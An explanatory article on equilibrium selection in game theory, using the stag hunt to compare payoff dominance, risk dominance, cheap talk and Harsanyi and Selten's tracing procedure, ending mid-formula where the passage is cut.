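# Equilibrium selection in games with several equilibria

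## Why a game can have several equilibria

Equilibrium selection is the study of which equilibrium players will reach, and which they ought to reach, when a game has more than one. Game theory studies situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own, such as two firms setting prices or two drivers meeting on a narrow road. Its standard tool is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Many games have several Nash equilibria, sometimes with one much better for everyone than another, and the definition gives no way to choose between them. John Nash, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who shared the 1994 Nobel memorial prize in economics, all worked on this problem. Nash found a solution for one class of bargaining games, and Harsanyi and Selten built a theory meant to cover games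 in general.

### Games, best replies and equilibrium

A game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for every player at every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player, all things considered, and a player who is unsure what will happen tries to get the highest average payoff. The players choose at the same moment and cannot sign binding agreements. A player may also use a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with set probabilities, such as 1/4 for one action and 3/4 for another. Choosing a single action for certain is the special case in which one probability equals 1.

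A player's strategy is a best reply to the other players' strategies if no alternative would give that player a higher expected payoff. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) defined an equilibrium as a combination of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best reply to the rest. He proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed, but the theorem does not rule out several.

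An equilibrium is strict if every player who deviates alone ends up worse off, rather than just no better off. A mixed equilibrium can never be strict, because a player who randomises between two actions must find them equally good (otherwise he would drop the worse one), so he could switch to either without being worse off.

### The stag hunt

The standard example of a game with a good and a bad equilibrium is the stag hunt, which goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters set out separately. A stag feeds both well, but it takes two to catch one. A hare is a smaller meal that a hunter can catch alone. In the table, the first number in each cell is the payoff of the hunter who picks the row.

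| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the other hunter goes for stag, hunting stag yields 4 and hunting hare yields 3, so stag is the best reply. If he goes for hare, stag yields 0 and hare yields 2, so hare is the best reply. Both hunting stag is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. These equilibria are strict because a hunter who switches alone loses 1 in the first and 2 in the second.

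A hunter seldom knows for certain what his partner will do. Let p be the probability he assigns to his partner hunting stag. Hunting stag then has an expected payoff of 4p, and hunting hare has an expected payoff of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. The two are equal at p = 2/3, which is called the switching threshold of the game. The hunter should hunt stag if p is above this threshold and hare if p is below it, even though he would rather share a stag.

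The same number gives the third equilibrium, in which each hunter goes for stag with probability 2/3. Each is then indifferent between stag and hare, so neither can gain by changing his odds. Both hunt stag 4/9 of the time, both hunt hare 1/9 of the time, and they choose differently the remaining 4/9, for an average payoff of 8/3 each. This equilibrium is not a very plausible forecast of behaviour, because stag becomes strictly better for a hunter if his confidence that the other will hunt stag rises even slightly above 2/3, and hare becomes better if it falls slightly below. It is more useful as a boundary between the beliefs that lead to stag and those that lead to hare.

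The mixed equilibrium between the two strict ones is an instance of a general result, which van Damme (2002) sets out in *Strategic Equilibrium*, a survey of the field. Almost every finite game has an odd number of equilibria, and if k of them are in pure strategies, at least k − 1 others are mixed.

### Three kinds of coordination problem

In the stag hunt, the players agree on which equilibrium is better, and the difficulty is avoiding the worse one. Some other games with several equilibria pose a different difficulty.

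Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can each swerve left or right, and all that matters is that they pick the same side. One of the small examples in Nash's paper has this form, with a payoff of 1 to each player if they match and −10 to each if they do not. Both ways of matching are strict equilibria, and they are equally good. A rule based only on payoffs cannot choose between them, because the payoffs stay the same when "left" and "right" are swapped. A rule that treated the two sides alike would have to select the mixed equilibrium, in which each driver tosses a coin and gets an average payoff of −4.5, compared with 1 in either strict equilibrium. To settle on one side, the drivers need something from outside the payoffs, such as a custom or a law.

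In the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers a concert and the other a football match. If they go to the same event, the one who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they go to different events, both get 0. There are again two strict equilibria, but the players disagree about which is better, so choosing between them amounts to dividing the gains from cooperation. The mixed equilibrium treats the players equally, but each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3, so they meet less than half the time. Each then averages 2/3, less than the 1 they would get by giving way.

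Nash included a lopsided version of this game. Each equilibrium still pays one player 1 and the other 2, with the roles reversed between the two equilibria. If the players fail to coordinate, one who aimed for the first equilibrium gets −1, and one who aimed for the second gets −4. He added that "empirical tests show a tendency" toward the first. He gave no details of the tests, so the remark is weak evidence, but it is an early sign that the choice of equilibrium might depend on the losses from a mismatch as well as the payoffs at the equilibria.

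These problems are worth distinguishing because an answer to one may be useless for another. The rule "play the equilibrium that is best for everybody" sounds sensible for the stag hunt, but it doesn't apply to the drivers or the couple.

### Why a rational prediction should be unique

The existence of several equilibria in a game weakens Nash's reason for thinking that rational players would play an equilibrium at all. He gave that reason only in his 1950 doctoral thesis, according to *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a seminar held in the week of the Nobel award. In the thesis, Nash asked what a rational prediction of rational players' behavior would look like. He required that the prediction be unique, that the players be able to deduce it themselves, and that knowing it give no player a reason to act against it.

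Suppose somebody predicts that the first hunter will go for stag and the second for hare. The first hunter can work this out too, and once he has, he will go for hare, which makes the prediction wrong. Only a Nash equilibrium avoids this problem, so if there is a unique rational prediction, it must be a Nash equilibrium.

The argument depends on the "if". In the stag hunt, either strict equilibrium would hold if everyone expected it, but the hunters have no way to work out which one to expect. I should hunt stag if the other hunter will, he will if he thinks I will, and so on without end. Van Damme concludes that for Nash's argument to make sense, the theory must select a single equilibrium in each game. On this view, selection is a missing premise in the case for Nash equilibrium, not just a way to get sharper forecasts.

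Van Damme also considers giving up on a single prediction and asking only which actions rationality excludes. The procedure removes every action that is not a best reply to any belief about the other players, then repeats with the remaining actions until no more can be removed. The actions left are called rationalizable. In the stag hunt no action is removed, since stag is a best reply for a hunter who is confident the other will hunt stag, and hare is a best reply for one who doubts it. Two rational hunters, each certain of the other's rationality, may therefore end up at any of the four outcomes, including those in which one of them gets nothing.

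In some games, having several equilibria is not a problem. Nash called a game solvable if the players can each take their strategy from a different equilibrium and still end up in an equilibrium. Every two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has this property, so the players need not agree on an equilibrium. The stag hunt lacks it, because a hunter who plays the stag equilibrium gets 0 if his partner plays the hare equilibrium. Nash marked his versions of the road game and the battle of the sexes "unsolvable" for the same reason.

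### Why refinements do not settle it

From the 1960s on, game theorists tried to reduce the number of equilibria by adding requirements to Nash's definition. These refinements ruled out some clearly implausible equilibria.

One kind of equilibrium rests on a threat that a player would not carry out. Suppose the concert-lover chooses first and the football fan sees the choice. In one Nash equilibrium, the football fan plans to go to the match whatever happens, so the concert-lover goes to the match too. But if the concert-lover did go to the concert, the football fan would get 1 for joining and 0 for spending the evening alone, so he would join. Selten's subgame perfection rules out such equilibria by requiring every plan to remain optimal at each later point of the game, even at points the players do not expect to reach.

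Another kind of equilibrium is fragile. In the last of Nash's examples, both players get 1 if they both choose the first action and 0 otherwise. Both choosing the second action is an equilibrium because a player who deviates alone still gets 0. But if there is any chance that the other player will choose the first action, he does better to choose it too. Selten's trembling-hand perfection excludes this equilibrium because it allows only limits of equilibria in slightly altered games, in which every player occasionally takes an action by mistake.

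Neither requirement eliminates an equilibrium in the stag hunt. The hunters move at the same time, so there is no later point at which a threat could prove empty. Small mistakes don't eliminate one either. Suppose each hunter takes the wrong action one time in ten. Against a partner who means to hunt stag, hunting stag yields an expected 3.6 and hunting hare 2.9. If the partner means to hunt hare, hare yields 2.1 and stag 0.4. More generally, each player in a strict equilibrium prefers his equilibrium action by a definite margin, which a small enough disturbance cannot eliminate. Van Damme gives the corresponding theorem for disturbances to the payoffs. If the payoffs of a finite game change slightly, the new game has exactly one equilibrium near each strict equilibrium of the old one. Requiring an equilibrium to survive small disturbances of these sorts therefore cannot rule out any strict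 equilibrium, even a bad one.

Nash once reduced many equilibria to one by perturbing a game. In his model of bargaining, two people each name a demand, and both get what they asked for if the demands are compatible. Every exact division of the surplus is then an equilibrium. Nash introduced uncertainty about the limit, so that demands slightly too large would still be compatible with some probability, and then shrank that uncertainty to zero. As Kuhn and colleagues recount, only the division that maximises the product of the two players' gains remains. The method depends on demands that can vary by tiny amounts, because a bargainer can then test the uncertain limit by asking for a little more, whereas a hunter choosing between a stag and a hare cannot make such a small change.

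### Complementarities and the potential

One property that explains much of the stag hunt's behaviour is strategic complementarity, meaning that an action becomes more attractive as more of the other players take it. If a player's partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4p and hunting hare has one of 2 + p. The advantage of stag is therefore 3p − 2, which rises from −2 when the partner is sure to hunt hare to +1 when the partner is sure to hunt stag. In these two cases each player does best by matching the other, so both hunting hare and both hunting stag are equilibria.

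Complementarities make several equilibria possible but don't guarantee them. If a hare hunter facing a stag hunter got 5 instead of 3, the advantage of stag would still rise with p, but only from −2 to −1, and the only equilibrium would be for both to hunt hare. Van Damme reports that games of this class always have a highest and a lowest equilibrium in plain actions. When the two coincide, the players can find the equilibrium by repeatedly discarding dominated actions (those that do worse than some alternative whatever the others do).

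The other property is the existence of an exact potential. This is a single function P, defined on the combinations of actions, whose change equals the deviator's change in payoff for every lone deviation. If player i moves the game from combination a to combination b by changing only his own action, then

uᵢ(b) − uᵢ(a) = P(b) − P(a),

where uᵢ is his payoff. One function thus records the incentives of all the players at once. Many games have no such function, but the stag hunt does. Set P to 0 where one hunter goes for stag and the other for hare. A hunter who leaves the stag equilibrium alone drops from 4 to 3, so P must be 1 there. A hunter who leaves the hare equilibrium alone drops from 2 to 0, so P must be 2 there.

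| Potential | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 1 | 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 0 | 2 |

Both equilibria are local peaks of the potential, in that neither hunter can raise it by deviating alone. The peak at hare is higher, even though that equilibrium pays each hunter half as much, because the potential measures what a player loses by deviating, not how well off he is at the equilibrium. Suppose each hunter also received a bonus of 10 whenever his partner hunted stag, whatever he did himself. The stag equilibrium would then pay 14 each, and a hare hunter facing a stag hunter would get 13. The potential and the threshold of 2/3 would not change, because the bonus gives neither hunter a reason to change his own action. The two best-known selection criteria, payoff dominance and risk dominance, differ on whether such a bonus should count.

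### Three questions about selection

"Which equilibrium?" can mean at least three things. One is what rational players should choose, given that they know the game and can reason about one another. Nash's uniqueness argument raises this question, and an answer would be a principle that both hunters could apply before they set out, without having met.

Equilibrium selection may instead be a question about what adaptive players come to choose. Nash's thesis gives a second interpretation of equilibrium, called mass action, in which people play repeatedly and adjust to experience without necessarily understanding the whole game. Past play then affects which equilibrium they reach. In the stag hunt, hunters who start with hare and each season respond as well as they can to what their partners did the season before will keep hunting hare forever, however good the argument for stag. The difference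 is not only theoretical, since groups in laboratory experiments do get stuck at poor equilibria.

Equilibrium selection may also be a question about what a designer can make the players choose by changing the game. Suppose someone promises to pay 2.5 to any hunter who hunts stag alone. Stag is then the better choice whatever the partner does, so the only equilibrium is for both to hunt stag. If the hunters play it, nobody collects the money.

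## Payoff dominance against risk dominance

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium does. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant in the stag hunt because it gives each hunter 4, compared with 2 at the hare equilibrium and 8/3 at the mixed one. Many games, including those of the drivers and the couple, have no payoff-dominant equilibrium.

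Risk dominance depends on each player's deviation loss, which is the amount he loses if only he leaves an equilibrium. In a game with two players, two actions each and two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the players' deviation losses. A hunter loses 1 by leaving the stag equilibrium and 2 by leaving the hare equilibrium. The products are 1 × 1 = 1 and 2 × 2 = 4, so hare is risk-dominant. Harsanyi and Selten used both criteria in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) and gave payoff dominance priority where they conflict.

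### Why the product measures risk

The reason for multiplying deviation losses isn't obvious, but van Damme explains that the product test always gives the same result as two other tests that are easier to interpret.

Risk dominance can be determined from the players' switching thresholds. Let a be a player's deviation loss at the stag equilibrium and b his deviation loss at the hare equilibrium. If his partner hunts stag with probability p, the expected advantage of stag over hare is pa − (1 − p)b. This is zero at the threshold p = b/(a + b), above which stag is the better choice. Stag is risk-dominant if the two players' thresholds add up to less than 1, and hare is risk-dominant if they add up to more. In the running game, a = 1 and b = 2 for both players, so each threshold is 2/3 and the sum is 4/3, which makes hare risk-dominant.

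To see that this matches the product test, write t₁ and t₂ for the thresholds. The condition t₁ + t₂ > 1 is the same as t₁ > 1 − t₂, or

b₁/(a₁ + b₁) > a₂/(a₂ + b₂).

Multiplying out and cancelling the term that appears on both sides leaves b₁b₂ > a₁a₂.

The other test compares areas in a square that has the first hunter's probability of hunting stag on one axis and the second hunter's on the other. Stag is the best reply for both hunters where both probabilities are above 2/3, and hare is the best reply for both where both are below 2/3. These regions are the stability regions of the two equilibria, and their areas are 1/9 for stag and 4/9 for hare. In general, the areas are (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂) for stag and t₁t₂ for hare. The hare area minus the stag area is t₁ + t₂ − 1, so the larger region always belongs to the risk-dominant equilibrium.

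When the players are in identical positions, the risk-dominant action is the one that does better against a partner who tosses a coin. Here stag yields 2 and hare 2.5, so hare is risk-dominant. When their positions differ, one player's low risk can make up for the other's high risk. If the second hunter is bad at catching hares and gets only 1 from hunting them, whatever his partner does, his threshold falls to 1/4. The sum of the two thresholds falls to 11/12, and stag becomes risk-dominant, although the first hunter still needs to be more than 2/3 confident that his partner will hunt stag.

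### The axioms behind risk dominance

Harsanyi and Selten also derived risk dominance from four axioms about when one strict equilibrium dominates the other in a game of this size:

1. *Asymmetry and completeness.* In every such game, either the first equilibrium dominates the second, or the second dominates the first, or neither dominates.
2. *Symmetry.* If the players are in identical positions but prefer different equilibria, neither equilibrium dominates.
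3. *Best-reply invariance.* If two games have the same best replies to every belief, the same equilibrium dominates in both.
4. *Payoff monotonicity.* If an equilibrium dominates or ties, and its payoff rises for some player while all other payoffs stay the same, it dominates in the new game.

The proof starts from the two thresholds, which determine every best reply, so by the third axiom nothing else about the payoffs can matter. The second axiom makes the battle of the sexes a tie. In that game the concert-lover needs a probability of 1/3 that the other will be at the concert, and the football fan needs 2/3, so the thresholds add up to 1. Every other pair of thresholds that add up to 1 also fits some game of this kind, so all of these are ties. Raising a player's payoff at one equilibrium of a tied game lowers the threshold for playing it, and by the fourth axiom that equilibrium then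 dominates. Any game whose thresholds do not add up to 1 has the same best replies as a tied game changed in this way, so one of its equilibria dominates too.

Best-reply invariance is the axiom that excludes payoff dominance. Consider a rule that selects the equilibrium with the higher total payoff. It satisfies the other three axioms, and it selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium whenever there is one. But it violates best-reply invariance, because a change in payoffs can reverse its choice without altering any best reply. Suppose a landowner pays each hunter 3 whenever his partner hunts hare:

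| With the payment | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |

Hare is now payoff-dominant, because it gives each player 5 while stag gives each player 4. But the deviation losses are still 1 and 2, so the threshold is still 2/3 and hare is still risk-dominant.

Whether to accept the axiom depends on which question a hunter should ask. The payment is as irrelevant as the earlier bonus of 10 if he asks only which action is better for him given what his partner may do, but it matters a great deal if he asks which outcome the two of them should aim for.

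### More actions and more players

Risk dominance as defined so far covers only games with two players and two actions. *p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Morris, Rob and Shin, 1995) introduced a concept that also applies to games with more actions. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's equilibrium action is a best reply whenever he believes the others will play theirs with probability at least p, whatever he expects them to do otherwise. In the running game, stag is p-dominant when p is at least 2/3, and hare when p is at least 1/3. In any symmetric game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one that is p-dominant for some p below 1/2.

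With more actions, there may be no equilibrium that is p-dominant for some p below 1/2. Suppose the hunters can also go for a boar, which pays 5 each if both do and nothing to a hunter who tries alone. A hare hunter gets 3 whenever his partner goes for either of the larger animals. Hare is now p-dominant only when p is at least 1/2, because a hunter who thinks his partner might go for the boar is tempted to join him. Boar requires p to be at least 3/5, and stag requires at least 3/4. So p-dominance gives a strong reason to select an equilibrium in some games but no clear answer in others.

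The tests that agree for two players no longer agree when there are more. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) examines a rule of Werner Güth's that amounts to comparing products of deviation losses in a group of any size. Suppose hunting hare yields a certain 0.4, and hunting stag yields 1 if everyone does it and 0 otherwise. Each player loses 0.6 by leaving the stag equilibrium and 0.4 by leaving the hare equilibrium, so the rule favours stag however many players there are. But in a group of ten, a hunter who thinks each of the others will independently hunt stag with probability 0.9 has only a 39% chance of success, so he should hunt hare. Güth acknowledged that this insensitivity to group size might count as a major deficiency.

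### The case for payoff dominance

The simplest argument for payoff dominance is mutual advantage. Both hunters prefer 4 to 2, each knows that the other does too, and neither has to sacrifice anything to get 4. It seems odd to call them rational if they understand this and still hunt hares.

Using Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining, the hunters can reason from their shared preference to a choice. Both know that if they could talk, they would persuade each other to hunt stag, so they can reach the same conclusion without talking.

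Schelling also argued that people coordinate on focal points, which are outcomes that stand out to everyone. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, discusses a game in which two people in separate rooms each press a key marked "heads" or "tails" and win £100 each if they match. Schelling conjectured that most people would choose heads because it conventionally comes first, and a later experiment with smaller prizes supported this. In another of Sugden's games, both players win £10 if they both press a red key, £100 if they both press a white one, and nothing if they mismatch, so the larger prize makes white stand out.

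Almost everyone would press white, but it is hard to show that rationality requires it, because the players face the same regress as the hunters. Sugden cites the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who concluded that we cannot expect people to do their part in a salient solution merely because they are rational. The philosopher David Lewis thought people choose the salient option as a last resort, when they have no stronger reason to choose anything else. On this view, coordination succeeds only because people are known to be not quite perfectly rational, which is hard to reconcile with the feeling that pressing white is sensible.

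However, the example is weaker support for payoff dominance than it looks, because White is also risk-dominant. Pressing it is worthwhile if the other player will do so with probability above 1/11. The intuition in favour of White could therefore come from either criterion, whereas in the stag hunt the two criteria conflict.

Sugden's own solution is to address the advice to the players jointly. Unlike a chess book, which advises one player, a book on bridge can advise a partnership, whose members play their cards separately and care only about the partnership's result. If the two key-pressers count as a team, the best advice to them is "press white", and there is no regress because the advice covers both at once. Gilbert could still ask why either player, as an individual, should follow it, but Sugden suggests that it may be a mistake to think this question needs an answer.

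This is called team reasoning, and in the stag hunt it leads both hunters to choose stag. Michael Bacharach later developed a version that allows for doubt about whether the other player reasons as a team member. Suppose each hunter follows the team's instruction with probability w and otherwise hunts hare. If the instruction is to hunt stag, the average payoff per hunter is 4w² + 3w(1 − w) + 2(1 − w)². When w is above 1/3, this is more than the 2 each would get if the instruction were to hunt hare. A hunter who considers only his own payoff would choose stag only if w were above 2/3. Between these values, a team reasoner hunts stag even though hare would give him a higher expected payoff.

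Team reasoning also creates a problem for game theory, as Sugden points out. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Players reasoning as a team would both cooperate, which isn't an equilibrium. So anyone who uses team reasoning to choose among equilibria needs to explain why it should be limited to that choice.

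### Objections from individual choice

Van Damme and Carlsson thought the argument from tacit bargaining comes close to assuming that the group is rational. They wanted a theory that starts from what each player has reason to do. They also doubted that the better equilibrium is always the intuitive choice. A bet might pay you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet, and cost you $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both accepting is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but accepting makes sense only if you are more than 90% sure the stranger will accept. Van Damme and Carlsson expected many people to hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger beforehand.

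With three or more players, it is also unclear which group should do the reasoning. In an example from van Damme, one player can end the game, which gives all three players 1, or let the other two choose between actions A and B. If both choose A, all three get 2. If both choose B, they get 3 each and the first player gets nothing. If they choose differently, everyone gets nothing. It seems best for all three for the first player to continue and the others to choose A. But once he has continued, the other two both do better if they choose B. If he expects them to reason this way, he should end the game, and all three will get 1.

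The best-known objection, from Aumann (1990), *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, is about promises. The game there has the same form as the running stag hunt but is riskier. The good equilibrium pays 9 each and the safe one 7 each, while in a mismatch the cautious player gets 8 and the other 0, so the threshold is 7/8. The argument also applies to the hunters. A hunter who means to hunt stag wants his partner to hunt stag, because he then gets 4 instead of 0. A hunter who means to hunt hare wants the same thing, because he then gets 3 instead of 2. Both kinds will therefore promise to hunt stag, and the partner learns nothing from the promise about which kind he is facing.

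Aumann argued that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do", so it cannot create trust that is missing. Hunters who already trust each other can still hunt stag. His argument is a serious problem for tacit bargaining, because if real talk would not get the hunters to the stag equilibrium, imagining the conversation can hardly do so. Harsanyi found the argument convincing enough to abandon payoff dominance in 1995, as Charness (2000) recounts in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*.

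### When a promise is believable

Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin saw the force of Aumann's logic but suspected that talking would still lead people to the better equilibrium. Two properties of a message help explain the disagreement. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and only then.

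Farrell and Rabin (1996) illustrate self-signalling in *Cheap Talk* with a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. If only high ability would make a demanding job enjoyable for her, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claim to be able.

A promise to hunt stag is self-committing, because a partner who believes it will hunt stag, which makes stag the speaker's best reply too. But it isn't self-signalling, because a player who plans to hunt hare also wants his partner to believe it. According to Lo's *Language and Coordination Games* (2007), Farrell thought a self-committing message was credible, while Aumann required it to be self-signalling too.

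Which view is right may depend on whether a hunter decides before or after he speaks. If he has already settled on hare, he still has good reason to promise stag, and Aumann's objection is compelling. If he speaks first, he may expect his partner to believe him, and then his best plan is to keep his word. Farrell drew this distinction and thought matters "rather unclear" when the message comes first. Charness regards both views as internally consistent, because the speaker has a reason to be honest if his partner expects honesty, but none if his partner ignores the promise. Experiments have supported both views.

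A speaker's dislike of lying could also help players coordinate on the better equilibrium. Charness cites a model by Sjaak Hurkens in which sending a message has a cost and, however small that cost, the speaker always gets the equilibrium he prefers. Charness argues that if a false promise carries even a slight psychological cost, the model predicts this coordination.

Aumann's objection also depends on a feature of the payoffs that risk dominance ignores. Suppose the landowner pays each hunter 1.5, instead of 3, whenever his partner hunts hare. The stag equilibrium still pays 4 each and the hare equilibrium now pays 3.5, but a hare hunter whose partner hunts stag gets only 3. He no longer has a reason to promise stag falsely, so the promise is self-signalling and Aumann's objection fails. Yet every best reply is the same as before, the threshold is still 2/3, and hare is still risk-dominant.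 His argument therefore casts doubt on whether promises can lead players to the payoff-dominant equilibrium in some stag hunts, but it doesn't establish that rational players should follow risk dominance in all of them.

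## Harsanyi and Selten's general theory

Payoff dominance and risk dominance compare two equilibria at a time, but many games have more than two. Harsanyi and Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) builds the two criteria into a longer procedure meant to give exactly one solution to every finite game. If both hunters know the procedure, each can work out what the other will do. This would supply the premise missing from Nash's argument that rational players will play an equilibrium.

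Van Damme derives the theory from three requirements. It must recommend a single strategy to each player, no player may gain by departing from the recommendation if the others follow it, and the recommendation may depend only on the mathematical structure of the game. The last requirement excludes custom and history, so the theory must recommend that the two drivers on the narrow road toss coins, even where drivers customarily keep left.

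The requirement also matters in games with several stages. Suppose the concert-lover can take a payoff of 1.5 instead of entering the battle of the sexes. If the concert-lover turns this down, the football fan might infer a plan to go to the concert, since only a shared concert pays the concert-lover more than 1.5. Under Harsanyi and Selten's theory, however, the rest of the game has the same solution no matter how the players reached it. That solution, the mixed equilibrium, pays the concert-lover only 2/3, so the concert-lover should take the 1.5. The football fan would have to regard a refusal as a mistake. Van Damme considers both ways of reasoning coherent, but they are incompatible.

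### The steps of the procedure

1. *Perturb the game.* Assume that at every point of choice, a player takes each available action by mistake with the same small probability. The later steps solve this perturbed game, and the final solution is the limit as the probability of mistakes goes to zero. Mistakes make every point of the game reachable, so no equilibrium can rest on an empty threat.
2. *Decompose it.* A cell is a group of players whose incentives do not depend on anyone outside the group. If two pairs of hunters work in separate valleys, each pair is a cell. Solve the smallest cells first, then solve the rest of the game with those solutions held fixed.
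3. *Remove inferior and duplicate actions.* An action is inferior if another action is a best reply to all the same beliefs and to some further ones. Drop inferior actions, and replace duplicates with an equal mixture of them. If the game now splits into cells, return to step 2.
4. *Find the primitive formations.* A formation is a set of actions for each player that contains every best reply to beliefs confined to those actions. It is primitive if it contains no smaller formation. Each strict equilibrium is a primitive formation by itself.
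5. *Collect the candidates.* In each primitive formation, give all the actions equal probability and use the tracing procedure, explained below, to get from there to an equilibrium.
6. *Eliminate candidates.* Compare the candidates by payoff dominance, and by risk dominance where payoff dominance gives no answer. Keep those that are least dominated, and repeat until no more drop out.
7. *Substitute if a tie remains.* Average the strategies of the tied candidates, trace from the average to an equilibrium, and put it in their place. Then return to step 6, readmitting any candidates that the last round removed.

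In the stag hunt, only the two strict equilibria become candidates, not the mixed one. The theory selects the stag equilibrium without comparing risks because it gives both hunters a higher payoff. If the landowner pays each hunter 3 when the other hunts hare, the theory selects the hare equilibrium instead.

Payoff dominance often fails to single out an equilibrium, and the procedure then relies mostly on risk dominance. *General Social Agents* (2025) applies a slightly modified version of the procedure to more than a thousand games, as a benchmark for predictions of play. Among the games with several symmetric equilibria, the procedure selects a payoff-dominant equilibrium in 328 and a risk-dominant one in 1,026. These proportions depend on the collection of games.

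In bargaining games, the theory gives some sensible answers. If two people must agree on one of several outcomes and get nothing otherwise, van Damme reports that it selects the outcome with the largest product of payoffs, as Nash's bargaining solution does. If they are dividing a dollar and one of them can get α dollars elsewhere, that person receives the larger of √α and 1/2. An outside offer of 16 cents therefore leaves that person's share at 50 cents, but one of 36 cents raises it to 60 cents.

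### Tracing a path to equilibrium

For games with more than two players or two actions, Harsanyi and Selten define risk dominance using the tracing procedure, which Harsanyi introduced in 1975 as a model of how players' expectations might converge. The players begin with a prior, which assigns a probability to every action of every player. Their best replies to the prior usually don't form an equilibrium, so they have to revise their plans and expectations together.

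The linear version of the procedure uses a series of auxiliary games, one for each value of t between 0 and 1. Player i's payoff in the auxiliary game is

t · uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) + (1 − t) · uᵢ(sᵢ, p₋ᵢ),

where uᵢ is his payoff in the real game, sᵢ is his own strategy, s₋ᵢ is what the others actually do, and p₋ᵢ is the prior about them. When t = 0, each player simply responds to the prior, and there is normally only one equilibrium. When t = 1, the players are in the real game. The procedure follows a continuous path of equilibria from t = 0 to t = 1, and the equilibrium at the end of the path is the result.

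For the hunters, mixing the payoffs amounts to mixing beliefs. Suppose the prior probability that a hunter's partner will hunt stag is p, and the partner currently plans to hunt stag with probability q. The hunter then responds as if his partner will hunt stag with probability tq + (1 − t)p. He chooses stag if this probability is above 2/3 and hare if it is below.

With a prior of 0.5 that the first hunter will hunt stag and 0.9 that the second will, the first hunter starts with stag because he responds to the 0.9, and the second starts with hare because he responds to the 0.5. As t rises, each hunter gives more weight to the other's current plan. The probability that the first hunter assigns to his partner hunting stag falls as 0.9(1 − t), and he switches to hare when it reaches 2/3, at t = 7/27, or about 0.26. The second hunter's corresponding probability rises as t + 0.5(1 − t) but would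 not reach 2/3 until t = 1/3, so the first hunter switches first. Both then hunt hare, neither has a reason to change again, and tracing ends at the hare equilibrium.

Raising the prior on the first hunter from 0.5 to 0.6 reverses the outcome. The first hunter would still switch at t = 7/27, but the second hunter now assigns probability t + 0.6(1 − t) to the first hunting stag, which reaches 2/3 at t = 1/6, or about 0.17. He switches to stag while the first hunter is still planning to hunt stag, and tracing ends at the stag equilibrium.

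### Where the prior comes from

Harsanyi noted that the result depends heavily on the prior. In the running game, tracing leads to stag from one-sixth of all possible pairs of prior probabilities and to hare from almost all the rest. Liu (2011), in *Robust Equilibria under Linear Tracing Procedure*, studied the set of priors that lead to a given equilibrium. A prior that is already an equilibrium always leads to itself, but averaging two priors that lead to the same equilibrium can produce one that leads elsewhere. For example, tracing ends at hare from a prior of 0.45 on one hunter and 1 on the other, whichever hunter has which, but it ends at stag from the average of these two priors, 0.725 on each hunter.

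Harsanyi and Selten's theory is supposed to depend only on the game, so they construct the prior from the two equilibria under comparison. Each player supposes that the others already know which equilibrium is the solution. He gives probability z to one equilibrium and 1 − z to the other, and chooses his best reply. The others know that he reasons this way but don't know his z, so they treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The prior probability of an action is then the share of z values for which it is the best reply.

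In the running game, a hunter chooses stag if his z for the stag equilibrium is above 2/3. A uniformly distributed z is above 2/3 one-third of the time, so the constructed prior on stag is 1/3. Both hunters respond to this prior by hunting hare. As t rises, each gives more weight to the other's plan to hunt hare, so neither switches, and tracing ends at hare. The hare equilibrium is therefore risk-dominant, which matches the result from the product of deviation losses.

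The two definitions always agree in games with two players, two actions each and two strict equilibria. The prior probability that a player will hunt stag is 1 minus his switching threshold. His partner starts with stag if this probability is higher than the partner's own threshold, that is, exactly when the two thresholds add up to less than 1. The condition is the same for both players, so they start at the same equilibrium and stay there. With the constructed prior, the adjustment of plans matters only in larger games or when the thresholds add up to exactly 1.

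The prior is also more questionable in games with three or more players, where z describes a player's belief that all the others are aiming for the same equilibrium. Güth objected that this could misrepresent the strategic situation and lead to counterintuitive results. He proposed that a player should have a separate, independent z for each opponent.

### What the logarithmic version repairs

Linear tracing always gives at least one path from the prior to an equilibrium. Herings gave direct proofs of this in *Two Simple Proofs of the Feasibility of the Linear Tracing Procedure* (2000). But there may be more than one path. With priors of 0.55 on the first hunter and 0.9 on the second, both hunters are ready to switch at t = 7/27. From that point one path leads to stag, another to hare and a third to the mixed equilibrium.

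Such ties occur in the stag hunt only by exact coincidence, but in the battle of the sexes the game's symmetry produces them. The two strict equilibria tie on both criteria, so step 7 traces from their average, in which each person goes to each event with probability 1/2. Each person starts by choosing their own favourite, and at t = 1/3 both become willing to switch to the other's.

To resolve these ties, the logarithmic version adds another term to player i's payoff in the auxiliary game:

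ε(1 − t)αᵢ Σ ln sᵢ(a),

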